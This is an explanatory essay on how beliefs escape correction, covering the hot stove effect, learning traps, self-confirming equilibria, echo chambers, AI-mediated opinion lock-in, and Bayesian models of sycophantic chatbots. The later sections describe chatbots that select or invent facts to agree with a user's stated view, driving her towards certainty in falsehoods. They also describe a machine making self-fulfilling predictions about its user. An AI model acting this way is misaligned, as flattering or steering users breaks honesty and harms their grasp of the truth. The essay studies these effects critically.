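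Suppose that when Ruth is stuck, she can consult the manual, which is always worth 5 points to her, or ask Martin. His answers are worth 8 on a good day and 4 on a bad day, and good and bad days are equally common. Asking him is worth 6 on average, so it is the better option, but Ruth doesn't know this. She asks him once and keeps asking as long as his answers so far average at least 5.

If his first answer is bad, her average is 4. She goes back to the manual and never asks him again, so she never finds out that she was unlucky. If his first answer is good, she overestimates him at 8, but she keeps asking and her average falls towards 6. She still has a 9% chance of getting enough bad answers later to give up. Overall, 54% of people in Ruth's position abandon Martin for good, nearly all of them after a single answer. Across everyone who follows her rule, the final estimates of Martin average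 about 5 rather than 6, even though each person correctly averaged what she saw.

Forcing people to keep sampling largely prevents this. If a manager puts Ruth and Martin on a project where she must ask him ten questions before deciding, her chance of permanently giving up on him falls from 54% to about 8%.

The bias can arise even when people don't avoid an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and then averages all the draws. Her final estimate is −0.14 on average, and about 59% of such learners end below zero. On average, ten more draws bring an initial average of +1 down to about 0.17, while one more draw brings an initial average of −1 up to only about −0.67.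 The bias shrinks as the samples grow, so it is mainly a short-run problem unless people stop sampling altogether. It reverses if people sample more after a bad start than after a good one.

A Bayesian would give less weight to a small sample, and Denrell shows that this removes the bias on average. But if both the prior and the payoffs follow normal distributions, most Bayesian learners still end up with estimates below the prior average. Learners who start with good payoffs keep sampling, and some of their estimates later fall below that average. Fewer estimates rise back above it, because learners who start with bad payoffs collect less evidence afterwards.

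*Hot Stove Effect*, a web page summarising this research, applies the idea to trust. People who wrongly think that others are untrustworthy avoid them, so they never see the evidence that would change their minds. The page also cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that managers borrowed and invested less after working at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. That fits the hot stove effect, but the managers may also have learned something true about debt. Friends and employers can correct the bias by bringing people into contact with things they would otherwise avoid. The effect could also explain why people think better of their own group, whose members they can hardly avoid, than of groups they rarely meet.

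### Learning traps

Avoidance does more damage when people generalise from a bad experience. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In a simple form of their task, a participant sees packages one at a time and decides whether to open each. The participant loses a point for opening a package that is both blue and square, earns a point for opening any other, and earns nothing for leaving a package closed.

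After losing points on a few blue squares, a participant may decide that all blue packages are bad. From then on she opens only the others, and each one earns her a point. She never sees her rule fail because she no longer opens the blue round packages, which would also have earned points. If the four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, she earns two points from every four packages. That is the same as if she opened everything, and one fewer than if she refused only the blue squares.

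Participants tended to attend to one feature when they learned only what was in the packages they opened, but attended to both when they also saw what was in the packages they had refused. For Ruth, the equivalent of seeing inside a refused package would be hearing from a colleague how Martin had answered a question she had decided not to ask him.

Liu and colleagues (2025), reviewing earlier experiments, report that the trap persists even when learners have many chances to try the options that would refute their rule. Learners in the trap also often fail to notice when the rewards change. Age may matter. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure of a similar task better. The drawback of exploring is that some of the packages that look bad turn out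 to be bad.

### Beliefs about moves nobody tries

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) gives economists a general way to describe beliefs that survive because nobody tests them. It considers games that people play repeatedly. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs. Those beliefs match everything she observes during play, but they may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. The more familiar Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each player's choice must be best against what the others would actually do.

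Suppose that each week Ruth either writes her report alone or shows Martin a draft. If she shows him a draft, he either helps her with it or mocks it.

| What happens | Ruth gets | Martin gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth works alone | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth shows the draft and Martin helps | 2 | 2 |
| Ruth shows the draft and Martin mocks it | 0 | 0 |

Martin would help Ruth if she showed him her draft, since he does better that way. Ruth thinks he would mock her, so she works alone and gets a payoff of 1 every week, as she expects. Because she never shows him the draft, nothing contradicts her belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because Martin would actually help and she would do better to show him the draft.

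Ruth could discover her mistake by showing Martin one draft, but she may not think the experiment is worthwhile. Suppose her credence that he would help is 0.1, and that he always responds in the same way. She would expect to lose 0.8 points in the week she first showed him a draft. There is a 10% chance that she would learn he is helpful, which would be worth an extra point in every later week, so the experiment is worthwhile if more than eight weeks remain. If her credence is 0.01, it is worthwhile only if more than 98 weeks remain, or nearly two years. Ruth will therefore stay wrong if she is nearly certain, expects to leave soon, or doesn't think ahead. As with the hot stove, someone else could correct her belief by requiring her to share a draft.

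With three players, self-confirming beliefs can sustain outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Dana could each send their manager an anonymous complaint about the rota. Ruth keeps quiet because she thinks he would respond by adding early shifts, which she hates and Dana would like. Dana keeps quiet because she thinks he would add late shifts, which she hates and Ruth would like. They can't both be right, and one of them would gain by complaining, whichever shifts he would add. But they won't find out what he would do unless one of them complains.

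### When the truth isn't among the hypotheses

Ruth considered it possible, though unlikely, that Martin would help, so a single trial could have changed her mind. In *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) study learners who, unlike Ruth, consider only false hypotheses.

Suppose Martin is often late with his part of a report. Ruth is certain that each reminder saves a day, and is unsure only how late he would be without any. In fact, he would be two days late without reminders, and each one annoys him and makes him take a day longer. Ruth sends one reminder for every four days late she thinks he would be without any.

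She first expects Martin to be eight days late without reminders, so she sends two, and his part arrives four days late. She adds back the two days she thinks the reminders saved and concludes that he would have been six days late without them. For the next few reports she sends one and a half reminders on average. Martin is three and a half days late, and she lowers her estimate to five. Her estimate eventually settles at four days. She then sends one reminder per report and expects Martin to be three days late, and he is. Her forecasts are now accurate, but she still thinks the reminders help, when they are making him later.

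Trying something different won't necessarily correct her belief. If she sends no reminders for one report and Martin is only two days late, she will conclude that he is less lazy than she thought, or that she was lucky, because she hasn't considered that reminders might slow him down. To correct her belief, she must first consider that possibility, then compare several reports that had two reminders and came four days late with several that had none and came two days late.

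In Esponda and Pouzo's equilibrium, each person considers a set of hypotheses and acts on those that best fit the data her own actions generate. They measure fit by the average log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the hypothesis. The best hypothesis in her set may fit perfectly where she settles, as Ruth's does, or it may keep fitting badly. More data of the same kind will only make her surer which of her wrong hypotheses fits best.

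### Predictions that people act on

Ruth's reminders changed what Martin did, but her belief about them stayed false. In other cases, people can make a prediction true by acting on it. Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money today. If the forecast is 20% or less, only the 5% who need cash withdraw. If it is 60% or more, 90% withdraw. Between those two forecasts, the share rises in a straight line.

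Write f(x) for the share who withdraw after a forecast of x. The forecast comes true if

f(x) = x

Mathematicians call such an x a fixed point of f. This f has three, at 5%, 33% and 90%. The middle one is unstable, because a forecast of 30% leads to 26% withdrawing and a forecast of 40% leads to about 48%. A newspaper that kept revising its forecast to match the last result would end up at 5% or 90%. Its forecasts would then be correct every day, and readers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it knew something about the bank. The 90% forecast is correct only because the paper publishes it. If it didn't, and depositors had no other reason to worry, 5% would withdraw.

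At least one fixed point exists whenever small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in behaviour. The actual share can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast. Without this condition, there may be no fixed point. For example, if someone always does the opposite of any yes-or-no prediction he hears about himself, no such prediction can come true.

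Pavlovic (2024), in the course notes *Language processing*, applies the idea to a machine that learns to predict the person it advises. Bob consults a learning machine, Uriel, before he acts. Pavlovic argues that Uriel can find a model b whose prediction of what Bob will do, once b has advised him, is correct. The difficulty is that Bob's behaviour depends on b, so Uriel seems to need b before it can work out what b should predict. Stripped of the record of earlier exchanges, the construction gets round this in three steps:

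1. For any program y, let S(y) be the model that runs y with y's own text as its input. Uriel can build S(y) because it has learned to model its own running of programs.
2. Uriel learns a program β that takes any y and predicts what Bob would do if S(y) advised him.
3. Uriel applies the first step to β itself, and uses the result, S(β), as b.

The prediction b makes is whatever β outputs when β runs on its own text, by the first step. That output is what Bob would do if S(β) advised him, by the second step. Since S(β) is b, b predicts what Bob does when b advises him.

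Gödel applied a formula to its own description to construct statements that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023), in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, prove more generally that if a change in the world depends on the explanation someone gives of it, some explanation remains correct once its own influence is taken into account. They also construct explanations that anticipate their own later revisions, so that no later state contradicts them, and compare these to religions that can explain any observation. They note that a theory can be consistent and still wrong.

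Pavlovic calls b self-confirming, but its prediction about Bob is self-fulfilling in the same sense as Merton's bank example, because Bob's action makes it true. Other beliefs that Bob takes from Uriel can still be false. If Uriel tells him that the market is about to crash and predicts that he will sell his shares, he may sell, and the prediction about him will then be right even if the market doesn't crash. If Bob takes this success as evidence that Uriel understands markets, he is double counting.

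The construction makes strong assumptions. Bob must consult Uriel, believe the model it offers, and act on that belief. His responses must be regular enough for Uriel to learn how he would react to a range of models, including many it has never shown him. Uriel must also be able to predict its own workings. Each of these steps is only approximate, and the errors could add up. The construction fails if Bob does the opposite of any prediction he hears, since no prediction could then match what he does.

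The argument also shows only that such a model exists, not that ordinary training would produce it or which of several self-fulfilling predictions the chatbot would settle on. Some could be harmless, such as predicting that Bob will take a walk after lunch. Pavlovic and Pavlovic ask why machines would construct such beliefs at all, and answer mainly by analogy with people, who often gain from claims that become true once others believe them. A new social network, for example, attracts its first users by telling them that their friends have already joined. Pavlovic and Pavlovic say they have tested their constructions only on toy examples.

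Bob could measure how much of Uriel's accuracy comes from his own obedience by having it seal its prediction on randomly chosen days and opening the envelope only after he has acted. If Uriel is right on 90% of the days when Bob sees the prediction and 55% of the days when he doesn't, most of its apparent insight into him comes from his following its advice.

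## Echo chambers among people, and among users of one AI model

Everyone Ruth eats lunch with agrees that Martin is hostile. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, would call the group an epistemic bubble if none of them has ever worked with Martin, and an echo chamber if they have decided that anyone who speaks well of him is a flatterer.

A bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in opera and ballet, but might miss his own country's slide into fascism. The professors don't mislead him, but together they cover too little. In an echo chamber, members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, whom they regard as dishonest, unreliable or malicious. Members must share certain core beliefs, including reasons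 to distrust outsiders.

Supplying missing information can burst a bubble. If Ruth's friends have never met anyone who knows Martin, a chat with his former assistant could change their minds, because they have no reason to disbelieve her. In an echo chamber the same chat would achieve little, since they would discount whatever she said. Some researchers have argued that worries about echo chambers are overblown, because most people come across media from both sides of politics. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since someone can read the other side's newspaper every day and believe none of it. His reply doesn't show how common echo chambers are. His evidence is mainly a 2008 study by Jamieson and Cappella of Rush Limbaugh, Fox News and other conservative American media, and his own impressions of groups devoted to particular diets, exercise programmes and ways of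 raising children.

### Discrediting outsiders in advance

Suppose Dana warns Ruth that Martin charms anyone who might be useful to him, so his friends will say he is kind. Before the warning, Ruth might have expected a friend of Martin's to praise him 90% of the time if he were kind and 30% of the time if he were hostile, a likelihood ratio of 3 in his favour. If she accepts the warning, she expects praise 90% of the time either way, so the ratio falls to 1 and their praise is no longer evidence that he is kind. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption.

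When Martin's friends praise him, Ruth may also trust Dana more for having predicted it. Nguyen thinks a correct prediction like this gives followers some reason to trust whoever made it. But Martin's friends would also praise him if he were kind, so the correct prediction shows only that Dana knows what they will say. Ruth would be double counting if she took it as further evidence that Martin is hostile.

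Conspiracy theories can weaken outside testimony further by treating independent people as a single source. If ten people who have worked separately with Martin praise him, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, the reports together multiply the odds that he is kind by about 59,000. If Ruth decides they are all repeating a story Martin gave them, she will multiply the odds by 3 at most. Nguyen gives the example of Pizzagate, the theory that a Washington pizza restaurant was the centre of a child-trafficking ring. A believer went in with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other believers on his online forum concluded that he was a paid actor and took his statement as more evidence of the conspiracy.

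Distrusting most outsiders is sometimes right. Nguyen gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany, who would have been right to think that most people around him were corrupt and out to undermine his true beliefs. Everyone also has to rely on shortcuts to decide whom to trust, because nobody can personally check the work of surgeons, engineers and climate scientists. Nguyen himself, for example, dismisses the social and moral views of anyone who supports therapy to change people's sexual orientation.

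The difference is whether the distrust depends on how reliable the outsiders are. In an echo chamber, members discredit people simply for being outsiders. The German dissident could point to the party's control of the newspapers, which was a reason to doubt them whatever they printed. Dana could likewise point to an occasion when Martin's friends lied for him. But if she doubts them only because they like Martin, she is using her conclusion to dismiss the evidence against it. Someone who grew up in an echo chamber may find it hard to check whether her distrust is justified, because she would ask the people she has learned to trust. Nguyen thinks such a person can reason carefully and still be led further astray, and may have to rebuild her beliefs almost from the beginning to get out.

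### Counting one rumour many times

Agreement can make people overconfident even when nobody distrusts outsiders. Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone reads several copies of the same newspaper and grows surer of the headline with each copy. Followers who repeat whatever their guru tells them are like those copies. Agreement among people who think for themselves can cause a similar problem if you chose them for their views. If you pick advisers because they like a certain diet, their liking it should hardly increase your confidence in it.

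Suppose Ruth and Dana have both heard the same rumour that their office will close. Each started at even odds, and the rumour has a likelihood ratio of 2, so each now holds odds of 2 to 1. When they compare opinions, each treats the other's odds as independent evidence and multiplies her own odds by them, which gives 4 to 1. The next day they do the same again and reach 16 to 1.

| Conversations | Odds if each opinion counts as new evidence | Correct odds, same rumour | Correct odds, two independent rumours |
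| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| 1 | 4:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 |
| 2 | 16:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 |
| 3 | 256:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 |

After three conversations they are over 99% sure that the office will close, though neither has learned a new fact. If they had heard independent rumours, moving to 4 to 1 would have been correct, but going any higher would still have been a mistake. They could have avoided the mistake by telling each other what they had heard as well as how sure they were.

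Discounting each other's opinions can also keep the error within limits. In base 2, the rumour is worth 1 on the log-odds scale. Suppose each friend keeps that 1 separate and adds to it a fraction w of the other's latest log-odds. If w is one half, they settle at 2, or odds of 4 to 1. In general they settle at

1/(1 − w)

which is 10 when w is 0.9, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. If w is 1 or more, they never settle, and their confidence grows without limit.

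People's agreement can support a claim even when they formed their opinions by trusting others. Nguyen, following David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, points out that most scientists who accept climate change haven't analysed the data themselves. Their agreement is still some evidence for climate change, because they have good reasons for choosing which specialists to trust.

### Simulated groups

Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, simulated up to 1,000 agents estimating a quantity whose true value was 0.5. Each agent began with five noisy samples, which gave it an estimate and a degree of uncertainty. The agents then shared their estimates honestly, but each accepted another's estimate only if it lay within a certain number of standard deviations of its own. They fully trusted the estimates they accepted. As an agent grew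 more confident, its standard deviation shrank, so it accepted a narrower range of estimates.

Most estimates moved towards the truth, but some agents became certain of a wrong value. A wider reach made this worse, because it gave agents with extreme views a better chance of finding others who shared them. Madsen and colleagues then added "Socratic" agents, who sought out people with different views. When these made up 20% of the population, the similarity between linked agents fell by only about 2%. They made no difference when the other agents accepted only views very close to their own.

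Broadcasting the true value to everyone worked better, especially early on. It reduced the number of agents with extreme views but didn't eliminate them. The agents didn't distrust the broadcaster, and they updated on what they received. But by late in the simulation, they had taken in so many similar opinions that the true value hardly changed their views. Exposure to the truth can therefore fail to correct a group's beliefs even when the group hasn't discredited the source.

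Madsen and colleagues conclude from their simulations that the structure of a network can produce echo chambers without any cognitive bias. They present their agents as error-free Bayesians, but an ideal reasoner wouldn't ignore an honest estimate merely because it was far from her own. She would also know that everyone had started with only five samples each, so repeated opinions couldn't keep supplying new evidence. The simulations do show that a mild preference for similar views can have serious effects when everyone has it. *Cascades across networks are sufficient for the formation of echo chambers* (2021) goes further, arguing from another simulation that chambers can form simply because people quickly pass on information from a source they find credible.

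Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, made the double counting explicit. Their simulated agents searched a network of locations for an object and told one another where they thought it was. In one run, two agents began with a slight belief that it was at one of two locations, and the researchers restricted the agents' movement so they couldn't gather evidence of where it was. Both agents still became more confident, because each agent's message already contained the prior they shared.

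In another run, four agents that could move around began with a strong but false belief that the object was at location 1. Each eventually visited location 1 and saw nothing there. Each agent still believed the object was there because the others' messages outweighed what it had seen, an effect the researchers call self-doubt.

For example, suppose an agent's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the agent visits location 1 and sees nothing, it should divide its odds on that location by 4. But if three others each report odds of 9 to 1 in favour of location 1, and the agent treats the reports as independent, it will also multiply its odds by 729. Its odds end up about 180 times as high as before the visit.

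Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only what their latest observations implied, not their prior beliefs. Across a wide range of starting positions, however, agents that shared observations found the object about as often as those that shared beliefs, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. The double counting caused harm mainly when the group already shared a misleading belief.

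### A common AI model

People can also pass their opinions to one another through an AI model without realising it. Suppose Ruth's department uses an assistant that can read the team's shared notes. Ruth writes that Martin is difficult. Dana later asks the assistant how to approach him, and it tells her that colleagues find him difficult. Dana adds a note agreeing. When Ruth next asks about Martin, the assistant reports that several colleagues have had trouble with him, and she takes this as independent support for her opinion. The same loop can happen more slowly through training, when developers train a new model partly on what people wrote while using the old one and users then treat its answers as independent of their own views.

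In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that such loops will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity, and the users make new measurements in every round. The AI combines the users' opinions and sends the result back to them. It weights each user's reported confidence by λ₁, and each user weights the AI's reported confidence by λ₂. The users don't realise that the AI has learned from them, so they count their own beliefs twice.

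Whether the loop feeds on itself depends on how much confidence survives a trip from the users to the AI and back. The group locks in if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, the estimates approach the truth as measurements accumulate. Above it, confidence grows exponentially, just as it grew without limit for Ruth and Dana when w was too high. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the early ones determine the final estimate. With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

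Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the estimates never reach the exact truth, but the error may be tiny. With 100 users and a product of 1.1, the final estimate is typically off by roughly 2% of the error in a single measurement by one user. If the AI takes no measurements of its own and everyone trusts fully, the group's estimate stays fixed near the average of the first round or two of measurements. Its error is then at most about a tenth of one user's, because averaging 100 independent measurements removes most of the noise. The group would be nearly right, though far too confident. It could be badly wrong if the early users shared a misconception, but the formal model excludes this by assuming that their errors are independent.

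The result also depends on the AI becoming more confident with each user who agrees. If it averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the group would lock in only if users trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities an AI gains from sources other than people, would work against lock-in.

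They next ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people and an authority. The authority read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary, and the simulated people revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the run about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions were divided at first, with an average near the middle, and ended at about 0.9.

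This shows that the loop can occur in ordinary language, including on questions that have no simple true answer. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and the researchers had assigned their trust in advance. The language model playing them may also have been easier to sway than real people, or its own biases may have pulled the group towards one side.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts mentioned in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure is the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts chosen at random. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion, and checked their results with other measures.

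If the loop narrows what people think about, the diversity of these concepts should fall over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend should also turn downwards when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. On the main measure it did at all three version changes, though the result for the last change was less consistent on other measures. In an analysis that followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a fall in diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

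These results fit the hypothesis but don't support it strongly. A new version may differ from the old one in style and ability as well as training data, and people may start using it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure records which subjects come up in users' messages, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion on those subjects changed.

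### Losing diversity without losing accuracy

A group can lose diversity by converging on the truth, as when astronomers gave up the idea that the sun goes round the earth. For numerical estimates, a simple identity separates diversity from error:

average squared error of individuals = (error of the group's average)² + variance of their estimates

Suppose Ruth's colleagues estimate how long a project will take, and the true answer is 100 days. Their estimates average 110, with a standard deviation of 30, so their average squared error is 100 + 900 = 1,000. They then all consult the same AI model.

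| After consulting the AI | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone adopts the group's average | 110 | 0 | 100 |
| Everyone adopts a bad estimate | 140 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Everyone adds 40 days to her own estimate | 150 | 30 | 3,400 |

In the first case the colleagues lose all their diversity and become more accurate. The loss may still harm them later, because if circumstances change, nobody will have a different estimate that prompts the others to recheck theirs. In the last case they keep all their diversity and become much less accurate. Diversity and error also occurred together in Madsen and colleagues' simulations, where some agents ended up in separate clusters, certain of different values. A fall in diversity like the one in WildChat therefore can't show by itself that people are converging on something false.

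### When users also influence one another

In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, users affect one another only through the AI. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), people in a network influence their neighbours directly and each person also talks to a sycophantic chatbot, but no shared AI learns from everyone.

The network model tracks each person's log-odds on a false belief. The chatbot pushes people further in whichever direction they already lean, and their own habits of mind and the information the chatbot cites also affect what they end up believing. These three influences come from the same researchers' model of a single user, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026). In the network, people also move towards their neighbours' views, except for a few well-connected "teachers", who ignore their neighbours and move towards the truth at a constant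 speed.

Ghosh and colleagues derive a tipping point. The group's average belief can stay false for some time while the teachers pull against it, until the false belief is no longer stable and the average shifts quickly towards the truth. For this to happen, the strength of the chatbot's reinforcement, minus the teachers' pull, must be at least

2√(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which a person would drift into and out of the false belief without a chatbot. In the default settings for their illustrated simulation, the reinforcement is 1, r₁ is 0.8 and r₂ is 0.4, so the required value is 1.13. The condition fails even before the teachers' pull is subtracted. With those settings, the equations imply that teachers would draw the group back gradually, with no tipping point.

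The researchers also ask how to spend a fixed budget on teachers. They find that if the teachers start further into the false belief than the tipping point, a few very well-connected teachers who change their minds quickly do better than a larger, slower group. By the same formula, the larger, slower group does better if the teachers start closer to the truth than that point.

The derivation assumes that people conform strongly enough to stay close to the group's average. It was least accurate when conformity was weak, or when a person's neighbours tended to be neighbours of one another, as is often the case among friends. Ghosh and colleagues checked their formulas only against simulated people, so the strengths of the chatbot's reinforcement and the neighbours' influence remain assumptions.

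## Mathematical models of a user and an agreeable chatbot

If Ruth tells a chatbot that Martin is hostile and treats a reply based on her suspicion as new evidence about him, she counts her suspicion twice. Several mathematical models from 2026 calculate how far such exchanges could shift the beliefs of a user who otherwise reasons well.

### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths model a user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis. The chatbot generates data as though the hypothesis were true, and the user mistakes it for data from the real world.

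Suppose 100 people start, as Ruth did, with a credence of 0.2 that Martin is hostile. They expect a short email 60% of the time if he is hostile and 30% of the time if he isn't. Each person states one of the two views with a probability equal to her credence in it, so 20 say he is hostile and 80 say he isn't. The chatbot then shows each person an email made up to fit what she said. Short emails go to 12 of the 20 and 24 of the 80.

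The 36 people who saw a short email raise their credence in his hostility to 1/3, and the 64 who saw a longer one lower theirs to 1/8. The average is now

(36 × 1/3 + 64 × 1/8) / 100 = 0.2

which is where it started. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Bayes' rule divides by p(d), the overall probability that the user gives to seeing the data d. If people state their views in proportion to their credences, and the chatbot samples from whatever they state, then d turns up with exactly that probability. Averaged over all the data that might turn up, the posterior credence in a hypothesis h is

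Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

If the source had been unbiased and Martin friendly, only 30 of the 100 would have seen a short email. Their average credence that he was hostile would have fallen to 0.1875 after one email, and towards zero after many.

Suppose the conversations continue, and in each round everyone states a view again in proportion to her latest credence. The average credence stays at 0.2, but each email moves a person's credence up or down, and these movements shrink toward zero only as her credence approaches 0 or 1. If everyone ends up near 0 or 1 and the average is still 0.2, 20 of them must be certain that Martin is hostile and 80 certain that he isn't. The chance of ending up certain of a falsehood therefore equals its prior probability. If Martin is friendly, 20 people are certain of something false, and if he is hostile, 80 are. His actual character doesn't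 affect how many people hold each belief, because nothing in the conversations came from him.

Batista and Griffiths redraw the hypothesis each round for their result about the population. To show that individuals become overconfident, they instead consider someone who keeps getting examples of the same hypothesis. Both versions produce the same sequences of data with the same probabilities if the fixed hypothesis is picked at the start with a 20% chance of "hostile".

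The average does move if all 100 people name the view they find likelier. They would all say that Martin wasn't hostile, and their average credence in his hostility would fall to 0.1875, as if they had heard from a friendly Martin himself. If they had started at 0.8, they would all say that he was hostile, and the average would rise to about 0.81. A chatbot that samples from the leading hypothesis strengthens it, whether or not it is true.

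### A conversation in four moves

Real chatbots also pass on some genuine information, and they don't always agree. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model that allows for both. A user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. In the model they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four moves:

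1. The user states a view, choosing it at random in proportion to her credence. At a credence of 0.7 that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. One might be whether a new study found a link between vaccines and autism, and the other whether a child had a sore arm or a severe allergic reaction after a flu shot. Each fact independently points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5.
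3. The chatbot sends the user one claim. With probability π it behaves sycophantically and sends the claim that most supports the view she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her credence by Bayes' rule, according to what she believes about how the chatbot chooses its claims.

The rate of sycophancy, π, runs from 0 for an impartial chatbot to 1 for one that always favors the user's stated view. A sycophant that can hallucinate invents a supporting fact when it has none. A factual sycophant must send one of the two true facts, even if both contradict the user. Both kinds follow the user's view rather than promote a fixed one, so if she says in the next round that vaccines are safe, they will favor that view instead.

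Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

The first user in the paper is naive and assumes the chatbot is impartial. She therefore gives each message a likelihood ratio of 3/5 to 2/5, or 1.5, in favour of the view it supports. These settings also imply some figures that the paper doesn't give. To move from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the falsehood, she needs 12 more messages for it than for the truth, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. An impartial source supports the falsehood 40% of the time, so the chance that it ever gives the falsehood a lead of 12 messages is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%, however long the conversation lasts.

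### Inventing facts and selecting them

With a hallucinating sycophant and a naive user, the rate of catastrophic spirals rose steadily with π. It was clearly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1. At that point the chatbot's messages carry no information about vaccines, so the user is as likely to end up certain of the falsehood as of the truth. Chandra and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the opinion the user first expresses. In a calculation based on their settings, about 74% of users end up on the side they first named, so that opinion strongly influences the outcome but does not determine it.

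False information alone can mislead a naive user, so the researchers also simulated a chatbot that hallucinated at random, regardless of what she had said. Spirals were more common than with an impartial source, but rarer than with a sycophant at every π above zero. At π = 1, again by calculation from the settings, random claims would give the falsehood a lead of 12 in about 23% of 100-round conversations, compared with 50% for the sycophant. The sycophant causes more spirals because when the user states the false view, its next claim is more likely to support that view. A random false claim also makes her more likely to state the false view, but her statement doesn't affect the next claim.

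Making the sycophant factual reduced the rate of spirals, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1. True facts can still mislead the user. Suppose she has just said that vaccines are dangerous. The probability that both facts point towards safety is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the other 64% of cases, at least one fact supports her, so a factual sycophant can back up her false view. An impartial source backs it up 40% of the time.

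The paper shows most of its rates in graphs. The chance that a naive user ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood can also be worked out directly from the settings:

| Rate of sycophancy, π | Hallucinating sycophant | Factual sycophant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

These figures put no limit on the length of the conversation. Stopping after 100 rounds lowers some of them slightly.

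The user's credence also affects which way the messages tend to push her. Write q for her credence in the falsehood. With a factual sycophant at π = 1, a message supports the falsehood 64% of the time when she has stated it, which happens with probability q. When she has stated the truth, a message supports the falsehood only if both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. Altogether, the share of messages supporting the falsehood is

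0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This passes one half when q is about 0.71. The conversation tends to bring her back to the truth if her credence is below that level, even though the chatbot tries to agree with her, and tends to make her surer of the falsehood if it is above. She starts at 0.5, so she needs an early run of misleading facts to raise her credence past that level.

For lower rates of sycophancy, the turning point is at

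q = 0.5 + 0.208/π

The credence above which the messages favour the falsehood on average is about 0.85 when π is 0.6, and it reaches 1 when π is about 0.42. Below that value of π, a spiral can happen only by chance, as with an impartial source, although sycophancy makes it more likely. A hallucinating sycophant is more dangerous on this measure too, because once π is above one in six, there is a range of credences from which the user drifts towards the falsehood on average. Chandra and colleagues estimate from an earlier audit that π is between 50% and 70% for leading chatbots, which would be high enough for either kind of sycophant to cause such drift.

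The turning point depends on the assumption that the user picks her statements at random. If she always stated the view she leaned towards, the messages from a factual sycophant at π = 1 would favour the falsehood once her credence in it passed 0.5. People who have begun to suspect something probably don't argue the other side three times in ten, so the model may understate the risk to them.

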